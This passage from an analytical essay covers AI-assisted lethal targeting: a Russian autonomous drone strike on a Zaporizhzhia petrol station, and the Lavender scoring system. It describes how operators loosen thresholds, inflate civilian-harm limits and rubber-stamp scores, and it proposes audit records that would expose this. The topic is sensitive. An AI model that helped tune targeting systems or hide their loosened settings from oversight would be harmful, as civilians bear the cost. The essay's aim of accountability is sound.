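Poor flying seems to have been the immediate cause of the deaths, since the drone hit a building that was not its target. Better navigation might have saved those three people, but it could have killed others at the petrol station. The legal failure was the choice of target, unless Russia had evidence of military use that it has not made public. To be lawful, the rule would have needed a hard constraint against attacking petrol stations without such evidence, and a limit on civilian harm that covered the drone's whole approach as well as the point of impact.

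Autonomy still made a difference. With a radio link, a pilot watching the video might have seen the apartment building or the people sheltering and steered away. The pilot might also have carried on, since the operators had chosen the station as the target. Without a link, only the software could have cancelled the attack, and the reports do not establish whether it was able to.

Zaporizhzhia has since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This could prevent a strike if the drone is programmed to turn back when it finds no good match, but a drone that attacks the best match it can find might be diverted to something else nearby. A designer who wanted a cautious weapon would have to choose between these behaviors in advance.

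Somebody in Russia trained the software to recognise propane tanks, and somebody launched the drone at a petrol station in a city. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that "Machines are making decisions to strike," which may be true of the last few seconds.

### How a formal rule makes a permissive setting look respectable

A strike rule with a sensible form can still have reckless settings. If someone sets the threshold at 0.60 and the limit on expected civilian deaths at 20, and leaves the no-strike list almost empty, the software will approve a large number of attacks and correctly record each one as compliant.

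An officer might refuse an order to kill a family of eight on the chance that the father is a low-ranking militant. But if the same officer sees a form showing that the score is above the cut-off, the expected deaths are within the limit and the voice on the phone is male, refusing means disagreeing with a system that his superiors have approved. B. said of Lavender, "It has proven itself." Another source said that even when officers did not know that the machine was right about someone, they knew that "statistically it's fine".

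A target list's overall accuracy rate does not by itself justify a particular strike. If 90 of 100 names are right, the other ten people are still civilians, and a second look might identify some of them. Courts and commanders accept error rates because some mistakes are unavoidable, but a mistake that an analyst could find in five minutes is avoidable. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to each attack, so passing a test on a sample does not meet that duty for the rest of the list.

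B. had a reasonable argument for relying on statistics. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October 2023. But a fixed cut-off can restrain anger and grief only if angry people cannot lower it, and by B.'s account the cut-off fell when superiors demanded more targets. He also said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier. Software that spares soldiers the distress of killing may also remove a reason they hesitate.

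People who use a formal rule can also each leave the judgment to another part of the process. The army says an analyst decides whether a target is lawful, but B. says he had "zero added value as a human", apart from providing a stamp of approval. If commanders relied on the analysts to judge each case while the analysts relied on the score, nobody judged whether the man in the house was a lawful target.

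### Records that would reveal a permissive setting

People can loosen a rule without touching its formula, so each kind of change needs its own record:

| What people loosen | What stays the same | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off | The model and its scores | A dated log of every cut-off, with who changed it and why |
| The definition of a militant | The cut-off | Every version of the labelling instructions and training data |
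| The permitted civilian deaths | The identification of the target | The orders, the estimate for each strike and the later count of the dead |
| The human check | The signature on the form | The time spent on each name and the share of names rejected |
| The kinds of object a drone may attack | How well it recognises them | The list in its software and the legal reasons for each entry |

An outsider could use these records to detect pressure for more targets without knowing whether any particular target was a militant. The logged cut-off might be 80 whenever officers had hundreds of names waiting and 65 whenever the list ran low. If the intelligence hadn't changed, the demand for targets was moving the cut-off.

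The proportion of names that analysts reject would be a test of whether they are really checking them. If 10% of names are wrong and analysts catch half of the errors, they should reject about 50 names in every 1,000. If a unit rejects only two or three, either its model is much better than it claims or its analysts are not really checking. To find out which, reviewers could give a random sample of approved names, plus extra names from just above the cut-off, to analysts who do not know the scores.

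The casualty estimates might also show signs of manipulation. If the limit is 20 and the log contains many strikes with an estimate of 19 or 20 but almost none with 21 or 22, somebody has probably been adjusting the estimates to stay within the limit. Investigators could measure by how much if they could reach the site, establish who was there, and compare the estimates with the number of people who died.

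Armies will not publish most of this during a war, with good reason, since an enemy who knew which features raised a score could avoid them. But an inspector or court with security clearance could examine the full log and publish only totals. To stop anyone from rewriting the log after a bad strike, the army could lodge a sealed copy of each day's settings with an independent body before using them. *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons*, an opinion article in Help Net Security (2026), proposes international rules that include incident reporting and the capacity for forensic investigation. Neither would help much if an army kept no record of its settings.

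Ukrainian investigators read the code in the Molniya drones without Russia's cooperation because the computers were not encrypted. Russia can easily encrypt the next ones. Investigators might then recover a camera and a circuit board from a strike on a petrol station without being able to read the list of things the drone was looking for.
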